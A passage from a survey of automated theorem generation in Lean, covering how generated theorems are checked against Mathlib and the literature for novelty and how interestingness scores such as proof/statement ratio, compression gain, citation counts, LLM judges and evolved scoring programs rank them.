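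`exact?` should miss `one_step`, because it looks for one theorem that fits the hypotheses as they stand. The proof needs two:

```lean
Nat.dvd_antisymm (Nat.dvd_of_mod_eq_zero h₁) (Nat.dvd_of_mod_eq_zero h₂)
```

A prover would easily find this proof, and reading it would show that the theorem is a duplicate. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) describes a check of this kind, which searches all of a proof's dependencies for library theorems equivalent to the claim. So far, someone has to list each theorem's equivalents by hand.

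A theorem can be useful even if `exact?` finds a match for it. Libraries keep some special cases on purpose, such as `Nat.dvd_antisymm`.

### Inequalities that follow from known ones

If a candidate is an inequality, a program can test whether known inequalities imply it. Pastorek's AutoGraphForge does this for graphs. Let κ be the smallest number of vertices whose removal disconnects a graph, λ the smallest number of edges whose removal does so, and δ the smallest number of edges at any vertex. Whitney proved in 1932 that κ ≤ λ ≤ δ. The candidate κ ≤ ½λ + ½δ may not appear in any book, but it follows from averaging κ ≤ λ and κ ≤ δ.

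In general, suppose the candidate is f ≤ R and the known results are f ≤ B₁, f ≤ B₂ and so on. Any weighted average of the known bounds, with weights wⱼ that are non-negative and add up to 1, is also a bound on f. The candidate is redundant if some average is at least as tight as R, which means that R − Σ wⱼBⱼ is never negative. To prove this, the program tries to write the difference as a sum of terms that can't be negative:

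R − Σ wⱼBⱼ = Σ sᵢ(gᵢ − Lᵢ) + Σ μₖEₖ + t

Each gᵢ is a quantity with a known lower bound Lᵢ, and its multiplier sᵢ is at least 0. Each Eₖ is an expression that equals 0 for every graph the candidate covers, so its multiplier μₖ can be any number. The constant t is at least 0. Finding suitable numbers is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The first example below is Pastorek's, and the other two use the extra terms. In them, ω is the size of the largest set of mutually connected vertices and Δ is the largest number of edges at any vertex.

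| Candidate | Known bound used | Difference | Why it is never negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ ≤ ½λ + ½δ | ½λ + ½δ | 0 | It is 0 |
| κ ≤ δ + ω − 1 | δ | ω − 1 | A single vertex already gives ω ≥ 1 |
| κ ≤ 2δ − Δ, for regular graphs | δ | δ − Δ | All vertices of a regular graph have the same number of edges, so δ = Δ |

The program may use a known theorem only if it holds for every graph the candidate covers. The third candidate is false for graphs in general.

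AutoGraphForge checks conjectures against a table of 559 known relations, including those that follow by chaining others together. This check flagged 33 surviving conjectures as rediscoveries. One of them, an inequality between a graph's radius and its independence number, was among Graffiti's conjectures before Erdős, Saks and Sós proved it.

Pastorek then classified the 100 survivors that hold with equality on the most graphs. Of these, 49 were known results, two followed from stronger survivors, and one had an unnecessary hypothesis. Pastorek knew of no reason to call the other 48 trivial or false. The filter recognised the 49 as known, which seems inconsistent with only 33 being flagged in the whole run. The table may have grown in between. Either way, the original filter let many known results through.

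Some survivors that were missing from the table also turned out to be easy consequences of classical theorems. One says that in a bipartite graph the edge-cover number (the fewest edges that touch every vertex) is at most the annihilation number, a quantity calculated from the degrees. If n is the number of vertices, ν the size of the largest matching, τ the size of the smallest vertex cover and α the independence number, the proof takes one line:

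edge-cover number = n − ν = n − τ = α ≤ annihilation number

The steps are results of Gallai, Kőnig, Gallai again and Pepper. The linear test also handles only linear inequalities, while the generator can produce bounds with products, ratios, square roots and logarithms.

### Searching by meaning

A program has to search by meaning to find a theorem that uses different concepts or exists only in a paper. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The search engine computes a list for every theorem in advance and returns the theorems whose lists are closest to the query's.

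Embedding models handle formulas poorly, so many search engines first use a language model to describe each theorem in plain English. Alexander, Leonen and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems*, found that a small embedding model placed the right theorem in the first 20 results for 25% of queries when it searched such descriptions, compared with 9% when it searched the original LaTeX.

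*Lean Finder* (2025) presents a search engine for Mathlib, trained on queries modelled on Lean users' questions. In a test with users' queries, people preferred its results in 81.6% of cases, against 56.9% for the earlier LeanSearch. *Lean Finder V2* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the engine's successor with other systems on 810 short queries that people wrote and 2,526 detailed descriptions of theorems, all with known answers. The table gives the share of queries for which the right theorem was among the first ten results.

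| System | Short queries | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| LeanExplore | 56.9% | 66.1% |
| Lean Finder | 69.8% | 91.4% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 48.5% |
| LeanSearch V2 with reranking | 78.0% | 87.3% |
| Lean Finder V2 | 89.3% | 91.9% |

The second column matters more for checking novelty, because a program can describe its candidate in full. When Lu and colleagues searched for the theorem that constant functions are even (f(−x) = f(x)), a full description ranked it first, but the phrase "constant function invariant under input negation" ranked it seventh. With detailed descriptions, Lean Finder V2 placed the right theorem among its first 100 results 99.2% of the time. A program could therefore retrieve 100 results for each candidate and check each one more carefully.

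That second test is essential because a search engine returns its nearest results even when the library contains nothing relevant. In *TheoremGraph*, Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far similarity can be trusted by searching 11.7 million statements from mathematics papers for the nearest match to each of 385,657 Lean declarations. A language model, GPT-5.4, then judged whether the two expressed the same result. It labelled each match "exact" if a mathematician could cite one as the other, "inexact" if it was a generalisation, a special case or one half of an equivalence, or "wrong".

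| Similarity | Share judged exact or inexact |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 87% |
| 0.8 and above | 48% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 23% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2% |

No threshold separates matches from non-matches. A threshold of 0.8 accepts more wrong matches than right ones, while 0.9 loses most of the right ones. The search can also miss a match. When Kurgan and colleagues tested the method on theorems whose informal versions they already knew, the right statement came first 43.5% of the time and was in the first ten 69.9% of the time. Some of the other top results were valid restatements, so the true failure rate is lower than this.

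Searching the literature is harder. Alexander and colleagues built TheoremSearch, which covers 9.2 million theorems, nearly all from the preprint server arXiv. Three research mathematicians wrote 111 descriptions of theorems they knew. TheoremSearch had the right theorem in its first 20 results for 45% of them, compared with 27% for Gemini 3 Pro and 20% for ChatGPT 5.2 with web search. Finding nothing with TheoremSearch is therefore weak evidence that a theorem is new. *Matlas* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers older work, with 8.07 million statements from journal papers published between 1826 and 2025 and from 1,900 textbooks.

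### A complete novelty check

Porto built a system, AViD Journal, that combines most of these tests. It takes a mathematics paper, has a language model translate the theorems into Lean and gives each theorem a verdict. The checks run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. The system tries the six tactics that Porto uses to detect trivial statements.
2. It searches Mathlib with Leandex, another engine that searches by meaning. If Leandex returns nothing, `exact?` gets 15 seconds.
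3. If Mathlib has a match, the system can compare the two proofs, in case the theorem is old but the proof is new.
4. If Mathlib has no match, the system searches TheoremSearch and Matlas. A language model labels each result as equivalent, more general, more special or different.

Porto compares two proofs by the sets of lemmas they cite, A and B, leaving out basic logical machinery. The distance between the proofs is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for disjoint ones. Porto counts two proofs as different if their distance is above 0.5. Two proofs that √2 is irrational shared five of 18 lemmas, for a distance of 0.72. Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes had a distance of 0.5, because the Lean versions of both cited Mathlib's existing theorem. The measure therefore compares formal proofs, which may lose the ideas that distinguished the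 originals. Porto tried it on only five pairs.

On Porto's 24 test theorems, the triviality check gave the expected answer for 22, and the other two had no clear right answer. The Mathlib search reported a match for all 18 theorems that reached it. This proves little, because Leandex gives no similarity scores and the system accepts the first result, so any query that returned a result would count as a match.

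Porto also tested the system on papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because the results were already known. Of 26 usable papers, Porto studied five closely, along with five ordinary papers for comparison. Seven of the ten translations succeeded, four from withdrawn papers and three from ordinary ones. The four from withdrawn papers were faithful, but the system detected none of them as duplicates. A manual check found that the other three misrepresented the original theorems, so they give no evidence about false alarms.

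The withdrawal notices named the earlier work in 12 of the 26 cases. Porto searched both indexes for each of the 12 by name and found none, so a better similarity measure or judging model would not have helped. Most of these works date from before 1991, when arXiv began, and one is a result of Hardy and Littlewood from around 1928.

The evaluation also showed two mistakes that any such system could make. The system first labelled a 2012 paper as already known because of a 2018 paper, so Porto added a check on dates. Three of the seven papers matched themselves because the indexes contained them. A generator that adds its own theorems to its search index would have the same problem.

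Withdrawn papers are an unusually hard test, since their authors had missed the earlier work too. Most of what a language model repeats is probably textbook material, which the indexes cover better. A generated theorem also starts out in Lean, so the system can skip the translation into Lean that failed in the comparison papers. It still has to translate the theorem into English before it can search the literature.

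### Why language models repeat known theorems

Language models learn Lean largely from Mathlib, and mathematics from textbooks and papers, so when a model writes a plausible theorem, it is often recalling one. Experiments by Lu and colleagues suggest that a model can retain much of Mathlib. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 5, a set of hard algebra problems to prove in Lean. It solved 34.0% without any semantic search tool, compared with 27.3% using LeanExplore and 30.7% using the first Lean Finder. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the model's own knowledge of Mathlib, together with plain text search. Porto cites the second round of First Proof, a project where mathematicians tested AI systems on unpublished problems. The systems did better on problems that resembled published results, and several times they followed an earlier proof line by line without citing it. Neither experiment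 counted duplicates among generated theorems, but both are consistent with models recalling known results.

A model may have learned a theorem and still be unable to tell whether Mathlib contains it. Mathlib grew from 161,483 theorems at the end of 2024 to more than 285,000 by September 2026. By these counts, a model whose training data included only the older version of Mathlib would be missing about 43% of the theorems in the newer one.

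Lemma names also change. In the Lean chat thread *Nat.le_lt_asymm* (Copley, 2023), users discussed why `le_lt_antisymm` had been renamed `le_lt_asymm`. The developers wanted "antisymm" for lemmas that conclude two things are equal and "asymm" for those that end in a contradiction. A model that had learned the old name could look it up, find nothing and prove the lemma again.

Theorem statements also change. An older Lean community page, *Divisibility in groups with zero*, states `dvd_antisymm` with the single condition `CancelCommMonoidWithZero`, which the current version replaces with two conditions. If a model reproduced the old statement from memory, a text comparison would not match it to the new one.

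### What duplicates cost, and when a rediscovery is useful

Duplicates of known results make a run look more productive than it was. Nearly half of AutoGraphForge's 100 top-ranked conjectures were already known, so its raw count of 6,522 is a poor measure of how many discoveries it made. Duplicates also waste computation when a system proves its candidates before comparing them with the library.

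If duplicates get into the library, people have to maintain several proofs of the same fact, and searches return several versions of it. Mathlib already has five versions of the divisibility example: `dvd_antisymm`, a version that concludes b = a, an alternative name for each, and `Nat.dvd_antisymm`. In a 2019 Lean community chat thread, one user had looked for a theorem about greatest common divisors in the wrong file, and another pointed out that half of it existed in three other places.

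The volunteers who review additions to Mathlib do much of this work. According to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), AI-assisted projects have caused a surge of submissions, some from people unaware of Mathlib's values. Liu and colleagues write that, beyond correctness, a reviewer has to check that a lemma isn't redundant, has the right level of generality, follows the naming conventions and is in the right file.

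People also rediscover known results. Kurgan and colleagues cite a study of 14,839 withdrawn preprints in which 357 authors gave lack of novelty as the reason. The harm comes mainly from presenting a known result as new. Alexander and colleagues note that AI tools have "solved" some of Erdős's open problems that papers from the 1960s and 1970s had already settled.

A known theorem can still be a useful addition if nobody has formalized it. The system in *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* rediscovered published theorems that had not been formalized. The formalization of the Ramaekers disproof also added some well-known facts to Mathlib, including lemmas about the radical of an integer (the product of its distinct prime factors). Mathlib previously had lemmas about the radical only for natural numbers.

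In *GenLimitLib*, Li and Zhang (2026) tested whether formalizing known results helps language models prove new ones. They built a Lean library from 30 papers on language generation in the limit, a young branch of learning theory. They gave language models 300 attempts at proving five unpublished theorems in the same area. The models succeeded in 48% of attempts without the library and 79% with it.

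## Scoring interestingness

A run can leave thousands of proved and apparently new theorems, which an interestingness score must rank. Different scores measure different things and can produce opposite rankings. The table compares two invented lemmas. Lengths are in tokens, the smallest units of Lean code, such as a name, a number or a symbol.

| | Lemma A | Lemma B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of statement | 20 | 20 |
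| Length of proof | 100 | 400 |
| Later proofs that use it | 8 | 0 |
| Tokens saved in each | 40 | – |
| Proof/statement ratio | 100 / 20 = 5 | 400 / 20 = 20 |
| Compression gain | 8 × 40 − 120 = 200 | 0 − 420 = −420 |

B's ratio is four times A's, but A has the higher compression gain because storing B takes 420 tokens and saves none.

### The proof/statement ratio

Write |S| for the length of a theorem's statement and |B| for the length of its proof, or body. The score is

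ratio = |B| / |S|

Gangloff credits the ratio to a 2026 paper by Patel and colleagues. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues call the same quantity deductive compression in *Compression is all you need* (2026). A high ratio means that a short statement summarizes a lot of work, which others can reuse by citing the theorem. A system can compute the ratio as soon as it has a proof.

Aksenov and colleagues give a counterexample from logic. Fix a formal system and consider the claim that no proof in it shorter than k symbols reaches the contradiction 0 = 1. The claim is short even for some enormous k, because a formula like 10¹⁰⁰ takes few symbols. But Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that the length of any proof of it inside the system grows at least like √k. Each such k therefore gives a theorem with a huge ratio of proof length to statement length, and hardly anyone would care about a particular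 one. A more everyday case is the claim that a given Boolean formula has no solution. For a typical unsolvable formula, logicians believe that even the shortest proof is exponentially long, because it amounts to checking every combination of values.

The ratio also depends on how the author splits a proof into lemmas. If someone moves most of Lemma B's proof into a helper lemma, leaving 60 tokens, B's ratio falls from 20 to 3, although the mathematics is the same. Aksenov and colleagues mention a version that avoids this by expanding every cited definition and theorem down to basic symbols before measuring. It would strongly favour results like Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a simple statement but a proof that relies on a large body of theory.

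### How clumsy proofs inflate the ratio

The length |B| depends on which proof the prover happens to find, and provers trained only to be correct write long proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a machine proof of one 2025 olympiad problem that runs to 4,357 lines of Lean and is 16 times as long as the informal proof by character count.

To shorten such proofs, Gu and colleagues first run a linter that deletes tactics with no effect. A small language model then writes many shorter versions, Lean rejects the invalid ones, and the shortest valid version becomes the starting point for the next pass. The model learned this without human examples, by trying to simplify 145,000 machine-written proofs and training on the attempts that Lean accepted and that were at least a fifth shorter.

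| Proofs | Average tokens before | Average tokens after |
|---|---|---|
| 194 from miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems | 334 | 75 |
| 75 from PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems | 1,468 | 811 |

The shortest machine proof of one university problem fell from 1,097 tokens to 76. If the problem's statement had 50 tokens, the ratio of proof length to statement length would fall from about 22 to 1.5. Ranking theorems by this ratio without first shortening their proofs therefore partly measures how needlessly long the prover's proofs are. If a shortener cut Lemma B's proof from 400 tokens to 60 but could not improve Lemma A's, Lemma A would rank higher, with a ratio of 5 to Lemma B's 3.

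Shortening the proofs reduces this error but does not remove it. Nobody knows the length of the shortest proof, so the computed ratio is only an upper limit on the true one. Gu and colleagues also found that longer proofs are harder to shorten, so long proofs probably keep more of their padding. The best results took up to 2,432 attempts per proof, which is a lot of computation for a run with thousands of theorems.

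A short proof can also require a lot of computation. Some of the shortened proofs ran much more slowly than the originals because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brute-force check of every case. A powerful tactic counts as one token no matter how much computation it does, so a theorem's ratio can fall just because someone has improved Lean's automation.

### Compression gain

The compression gain of a theorem t compares what it saves with what it costs to store:

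gain(t) = Σₚ [L(p without t) − L(p with t)] − (|S| + |B|)

The sum runs over a chosen collection of proofs p, and L is the length of a proof. Lemma A adds 120 tokens, which the savings offset by its third use, and each later use saves more.

The idea behind this formula comes from *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Malkin, 2024), which compares a library of theorems to a scientific theory, which should be short and explain many observations. Provable statements correspond to the observations, so a good library is small and many statements can be proved from it in a few steps. A new theorem is useful if adding it improves this balance. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" does not help, because the result is about as long as the hundred were. An ugly variant of a known theorem does not help either, unless it is shorter or helps to prove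 something that the original does not.

Calculating this for all provable statements takes too much compute, so the token formula uses a limited set of proofs. A lemma's gain therefore depends on when it is calculated. When a run has just produced Lemma A, the eight later proofs don't exist yet, so its gain is −120. A system can either wait for later proofs or use the new lemma to try to shorten proofs already in the library.

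The gain also depends on how short the proofs without the lemma are. If a shortener found proofs that avoided Lemma A and were only ten tokens longer each, the gain would be 8 × 10 − 120 = −40.

A theorem's gain depends on which theorems are already in the library. Suppose a run also produces Lemma A′, a rewording of A that could replace it in the same eight proofs. Each has a gain of 200 on its own, but together they save 320 tokens and add 240, for a gain of 80. Once A is in the library, A′ has a gain of −120. The scorer should therefore add theorems one at a time and recompute the gains after each, which also penalises near-duplicates that the novelty check missed.

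Convenience lemmas are the standard counterexample to using gain as a measure of interestingness. A lemma with a 10-token statement and a 5-token proof that saves two tokens in each of 1,000 proofs has a gain of 1,985, almost ten times that of Lemma A, yet a mathematician would call it bookkeeping. Conversely, a theorem that settles a famous question but has no use in later proofs has a negative gain.

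### Compression through definitions

Aksenov and colleagues go further and argue that compressibility separates the mathematics people care about from everything else that is provable. Their basic example is the decimal system. Writing 999,999 in tally marks takes 999,999 marks. With names for 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, it takes 54 symbols, nine of each size. Each additional name extends the range tenfold, so a few names are enough to write very large numbers briefly.

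This works because the order of the marks doesn't matter. When order matters, as in sequences of the letters a and b, there are 2ʳ strings of length r, too many for a modest list of abbreviations to cover. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of named strings of each length grows only like a power of that length, the names extend the reach by at most a constant factor.

To see which case mathematics resembles, Aksenov and colleagues measured an October 2025 version of Mathlib with about 464,000 entries. An entry's wrapped length is the number of tokens in it as written. Its unwrapped length is the number of basic symbols left after repeatedly replacing every cited entry with its contents, down to Lean's core. Depth is the number of layers this takes. The typical wrapped length stayed at roughly 50 to 120 tokens at most depths up to 300, while the unwrapped length about doubled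 with each layer and reached 10¹⁰⁴ for the longest entry. They conclude that human mathematics behaves like the decimal system, inside a formal universe that behaves like the strings. The doubling by itself is weak evidence, since any library in which each entry cites at least two from the layer below would show it.

The measurements suggest another score, reductive compression:

T₀ = (unwrapped length of statement and proof) / (wrapped length of statement and proof)

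High compressibility means that the surrounding definitions allow the mathematics to be written much more briefly. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, propose that agents exploring mathematics measure compressibility as they go and move towards areas where it is high.

T₀ is a poor guide for ranking individual theorems. Mathlib's `infinitesimal_zero` states that zero is infinitesimal in the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the real numbers. The theorem has eight tokens as written and 3.6 × 10³¹ when unwrapped, so its T₀ is about 4.5 × 10³⁰, which comes entirely from the definitions it mentions. Aksenov and colleagues note that the same is true of many abbreviations and special cases, and they suggest averaging T₀ over a region instead of scoring single entries. They also warn that T₀ could push an agent towards abstraction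 for its own sake.

### Later use

The simplest measure of usefulness is a count:

use(t) = the number of later theorems whose proofs cite t

By use count, Lemma A scores 8 and Lemma B scores 0. Bengio and Whitammer suggest use counts as an easily computed estimate of compression. The count ignores how much each use saves, so a lemma of A's size that saves one token in each of 100 proofs has a use count of 100 but a compression gain of −20. A lemma can also have a high count without being interesting. Proofs constantly use Lean's `And.right`, which extracts Q from a proof of "P and Q", but nobody finds it interesting.

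A citation count also requires a definition of citation. Tactics such as `simp` and `rw` expand into many internal references to basic facts, so counting references in Lean's internal form inflates the counts for those facts even when no author named them.

Aksenov and colleagues propose, as future work, to weight each citation by the importance of the theorem that makes it, as Google's PageRank does for web pages. Imagine a reader who moves through the library at random. With probability α, the reader follows a citation from the current theorem u to one that its proof uses. Otherwise, the reader jumps to any theorem, with a preference for those that compress well:

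P(u → v) = α · w(u, v) / W(u) + (1 − α) · J₀(v) / Z

Here w(u, v) is the number of times u cites v, W(u) is the total number of citations u makes, J₀ is a weighted average of T₀ and the ratio, and Z is the sum of J₀ over the library. A theorem's score is the long-run share of time the reader spends on it.

For example, suppose we add a theorem C to Lemmas A and B. C has a ratio of 25, and its proof cites only A. If J₀ is the ratio alone, the jumps go to A, B and C with probabilities 10%, 40% and 50%. A and B cite nothing, so the reader always jumps from them. With α = 0.85, the reader spends 37% of the time on A, 35% on C and 28% on B in the long run. A ranks first despite having the lowest ratio because the high-scoring theorem C depends on it.

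The score has the same timing problem, since nothing yet cites a theorem that a run has just proved. α must also be chosen carefully, because putting too much weight on citations favors axioms.

### Difficulty and surprise

If a prover makes n attempts at a theorem and succeeds k times, one measure of difficulty is

difficulty = 1 − k / n

A theorem that the prover proves in 2 of 128 attempts has a difficulty of 0.98. The filters that discard whatever `aesop` can prove also measure difficulty, but with only two possible values. The score depends as much on the prover as on the theorem, so a better model lowers the scores. Worthless statements, such as the unsolvable Boolean formulas above, can also score high.

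Statements that the prover never settles all score 1, although some may be defective rather than hard, as may be true of some of LeanConjecturer's unproved conjectures. In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 100 conjectures and gave an automated system called QED five hours to prove or refute each. QED proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 open. On inspection, 44 of the 54 were well-posed problems that QED lacked the ability or time to settle. Of the other ten, six lacked a necessary assumption, two were ambiguous and two contained too little information for a prover to use. A ranking by difficulty would have tied all 54 for first place.

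Bengio and Whitammer suggest a related score, surprise. Before seeing a proof, a trained model estimates the probability P that a statement is true. If the statement turns out to be a theorem, its surprise is −log₂ P. A theorem with P = 1 scores 0 bits, and one with P = 1/1,024 scores 10 bits. They reason by analogy with machine learning, where a model tends to learn most from the examples it predicts badly. Before anyone attempts a proof, the expected surprise can help to choose which statements to work on. It is highest when P is ½.

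This score rates arbitrary facts too highly. A model with no special knowledge of the digits of π gives any particular run of ten digits at a given position a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem stating which ten digits appear there then has a surprise of about 33 bits, and there is one such theorem for every position.

### Judges and critics

Asking a language model for its opinion is the most flexible method, and it works on any theorem at any time. The prompt defines the score. Gangloff asks the model how significant working mathematicians would consider a result. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) has a more detailed rubric, with several grades from 1 to 3:

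| Grade | Interest | Ambition | New mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few would care | A routine exercise | Existing techniques clearly suffice |
| 2 | Some experts would care | A substantial project | Known techniques need real adaptation |
| 3 | Highest grade | A major open problem | Fundamentally new ideas needed |

The judge can search the literature and run computations before it answers. It must list objections and base its verdict on them: proceed, revise, stop or cannot assess. Such a rubric sorts candidates only roughly. The three grades in the table have seven possible totals, so 4,000 candidates would average more than 500 per total.

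The typical counterexample is a famous theorem that the generator restates and the novelty check misses. Gangloff found that a judge's particular strength is its knowledge of the canon, the results that teachers and surveys treat as landmarks, so the judge may well give the restatement a top mark. A new theorem lacks this advantage because it isn't in the canon.

Long and colleagues use several critics instead of a single judge, with verdicts of accept, revise or reject. Their system, MECA, develops each conjecture together with partial arguments for or against it, called mechanisms. A mechanism consists of what it requires, what it proves, and the gap that remains. In one example, the mechanism bounds the distance between the steps of two slightly different optimisation methods, showing that the steps are nearly the same if both stay in a region where certain assumptions hold. The gap is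 the unproved claim that they stay in that region.

One critic checks whether the conjecture is well posed and not trivial, and another checks each mechanism for errors and circular reasoning. A third judges how much of the conjecture the mechanisms prove together. If they prove nothing substantial, the conjecture goes back for more work. If they seem to settle it completely, MECA sets it aside because it is no longer open. Only conjectures with real partial support and one to three precise gaps go forward. A final critic then tries to prove or refute the conjecture without seeing any of the earlier reasoning, which reduces the risk that it just agrees with it.

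Long and colleagues tested MECA by giving it older papers and asking it to reconstruct the main results of 20 later ones. An evaluator graded the closest conjecture for each later paper on a 100-point scale. MECA averaged 69, against 48 for a simpler system that drafted conjectures and then revised them five times. In the test with QED, however, the critics had accepted all 100 conjectures, and 21 turned out to be false or defective. Long and colleagues don't count the 11 refuted ones as failures, since a clear refutation is also a result, but they are failures if the goal is to generate true theorems.

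Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Moonshine*, describe an agent that also judges a conjecture by working on it. It looks for links to existing theories, derives what would follow if the conjecture held, and uses proofs and counterexamples to find conditions under which it does hold. Starting from the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map has an inverse, the agent formulated and explored a Neural Jacobian Conjecture for a particular class of neural networks instead of working on the original question. This gives a mathematician much more to assess than a number would, but a run with thousands of candidates would need a less compute-intensive score to choose which ones to explore this way.

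### Evolving a score

People wrote all the formulas above by hand. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues let a program search for one instead. They first built FERMAT, an environment that represents the development of a theory as a game with states, actions and rewards.

A state is a graph of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems the player has so far, with arrows showing which items led to which. Each item has a formal definition, a Python function that evaluates it, and stored examples and non-examples.

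An action adds an item or tries to settle a conjecture. Nine rules make new definitions out of old ones. Starting from zero, the successor function (which adds 1) and equality, a player can build up arithmetic:

1. Repeating the successor function gives addition.
2. Repeating addition gives multiplication.
3. Setting both inputs of multiplication equal gives the square.
4. Asking whether some z satisfies y = x · z gives "x divides y".
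5. Counting the divisors of y and requiring exactly two gives the primes, as in Colton's HR.

Four more rules make conjectures that one property implies another, that two properties are equivalent, that no object has a property, or that only certain listed objects have it. For number theory, the player can send a conjecture to Z3, an automatic prover, which has two seconds to prove it or find a counterexample.

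The reward is 1 whenever the player creates an item on a fixed list, and 0 otherwise. The number theory list has 180 items, mostly from an introductory textbook, ranging from basic properties of equality to Goldbach's conjecture. A second list has 67 items about the finite field with 27 elements, a system of 27 numbers in which addition and multiplication behave as usual.

Most actions earn nothing, so the player needs a score to choose among them. At each step, it scores all its definitions, picks a few at random with a preference for high scores, and simulates some of the actions that use them. It then scores the results and chooses one in the same way. The best score is the function I that leads to the largest expected total reward:

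I* = arg maxᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ]

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

To find a good I, Tsoukalas and colleagues use an evolutionary search called EvoAbstract. It keeps four separate populations of scoring programs written in Python. At each of 64 iterations, it shows GPT-4o-mini some of the best programs from one population and asks for a better one. The new program guides the player through 16 games of 60 seconds each, and its fitness is the average reward. Every eighth iteration, the model also extracts useful subroutines from the best programs and stores them in a library for later programs to use. Without this step, the method is essentially FunSearch, an earlier evolutionary search by Google DeepMind. One experiment took about 18 hours on 64 parallel workers.

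The table gives the average number of listed items found per game from three starting points. The measures in the first four rows below the random player come from HR.

| Score | What it measures | Zero and successor | Basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random player) | – | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | Share of items with the same examples | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Parsimony | 1 / number of inputs and outputs | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
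| Applicability | Share of known objects that are examples | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 1 / number of construction steps | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR measures combined | Sum with equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 programs | Varies | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 programs | Varies | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | Evolved | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
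| EvoAbstract | Evolved | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolving the programs clearly helps. Starting from basic arithmetic, the evolved programs found more than two and a half times as many items as the best hand-written measure. Programs that GPT-4o wrote in one go did not work nearly as well. They tended to favour items with long histories and many connections, which led the player to increasingly convoluted objects. The simple rule of preferring items with few construction steps beat their average in every case.

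There is much weaker evidence for the library of subroutines, the new part of EvoAbstract. EvoAbstract finished ahead of FunSearch only when it started from basic arithmetic. Its lead there was 1.57 items, and its four runs had a standard deviation of 10.5. It improved faster at first and then stalled. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute the stall to the model relying on the stored subroutines and no longer producing varied programs.

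An evolved score is at least readable. EvoAbstract's best program for the first starting point is a weighted sum of ten parts, and the largest weight, 0.2, goes to influence:

influence = (ancestors + descendants) / (1 + concepts + conjectures)

An item with 5 ancestors and 10 descendants, in a theory of 30 concepts and 9 conjectures, has an influence of 15/40, or 0.375. The name of the "uniqueness" component can mislead. The code computes it by counting the examples that are not also non-examples and dividing by one more than the number of examples. No object can be both, so for n examples the result is always n / (n + 1), which depends only on how many examples the system has stored.

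The evolved scores also fail in some cases. They overrated equality, which is useful early on, and the player then produced many redundant or vacuous statements about it. The player also mostly rediscovered definitions and had trouble finding the listed conjectures. Even the best average was about 24 items, or 13% of the number theory list.

The larger difficulty is that the same textbook list guided the search and measured its success, so the results don't show whether an evolved score would work in another field. A valuable concept that isn't on the list gets no credit. Transferring the method to Mathlib would also require a new list and new features, because FERMAT has its own small language and does not use Lean.

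Gangloff learns a score from human choices instead, such as which theorems Mathlib's contributors list as the main results of a file. It is a weighted sum of measurements φ₁, …, φₖ of a theorem x:

I(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₖφₖ(x)

Each measurement is a percentile within the theorem's field, so a topology proof's length is compared only with that of other topology proofs. The measurements include the lengths of the statement and proof, their ratio, the number of layers of results beneath the theorem, and how improbable the statement's wording is under a language model. They also include the variety of fields the proof draws on, measured as entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of cited results from field i. A proof that cites eight results, all from algebra, has an entropy of 0, and one that cites four from algebra and four from topology has an entropy of 1. Gangloff fits the weights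 of the measurements by logistic regression, so that theorems people singled out tend to score higher than the others.

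## How well the scores match what mathematicians choose

A score with counterexamples may still rank most theorems sensibly. To test the scores in practice, Gangloff collected the theorems that people had singled out in Mathlib and in research papers, then checked which scores rank them above the rest.

### Three records of what people single out

The method assumes that the more interesting people find a theorem, the more likely they are to single it out:

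Pr[y(x) = 1] = F(I(x))

Here y(x) is 1 if people singled out theorem x and 0 otherwise, I(x) is how interesting they find it, and F is an increasing function. Any one choice may be an accident, but over thousands of theorems the choices should let us rank the theorems by I.

Gangloff took a version of Mathlib with 280,657 theorems and kept the 237,115 that people wrote by hand. Three labels record who singled out what:

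| Label | Who chose | What counts | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | Authors of each file | The file's opening comment lists the theorem under a heading such as "Main results" | 3,205 |
| Curated lists | Editors of four lists | A list links to it, such as a list of 100 famous theorems or an undergraduate curriculum | 414 |
| Named theorems | The wider community | Its description gives it a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" | 1,684 |

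The labels barely overlap. For any two labels, 3% to 10% of the theorems that have at least one of them have both.

Each label is imperfect. The Lean community's *Library Style Guidelines* include a template with a "Main results" list, but its *Documentation style* page makes such a section optional, so an unlisted theorem may come from a file whose author skipped the list. The program that looked for names also picked up phrases like "Key technical lemma". Gangloff repeated the tests on the 1,098 theorems named after a person, and his conclusions held.

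### Measuring a ranking

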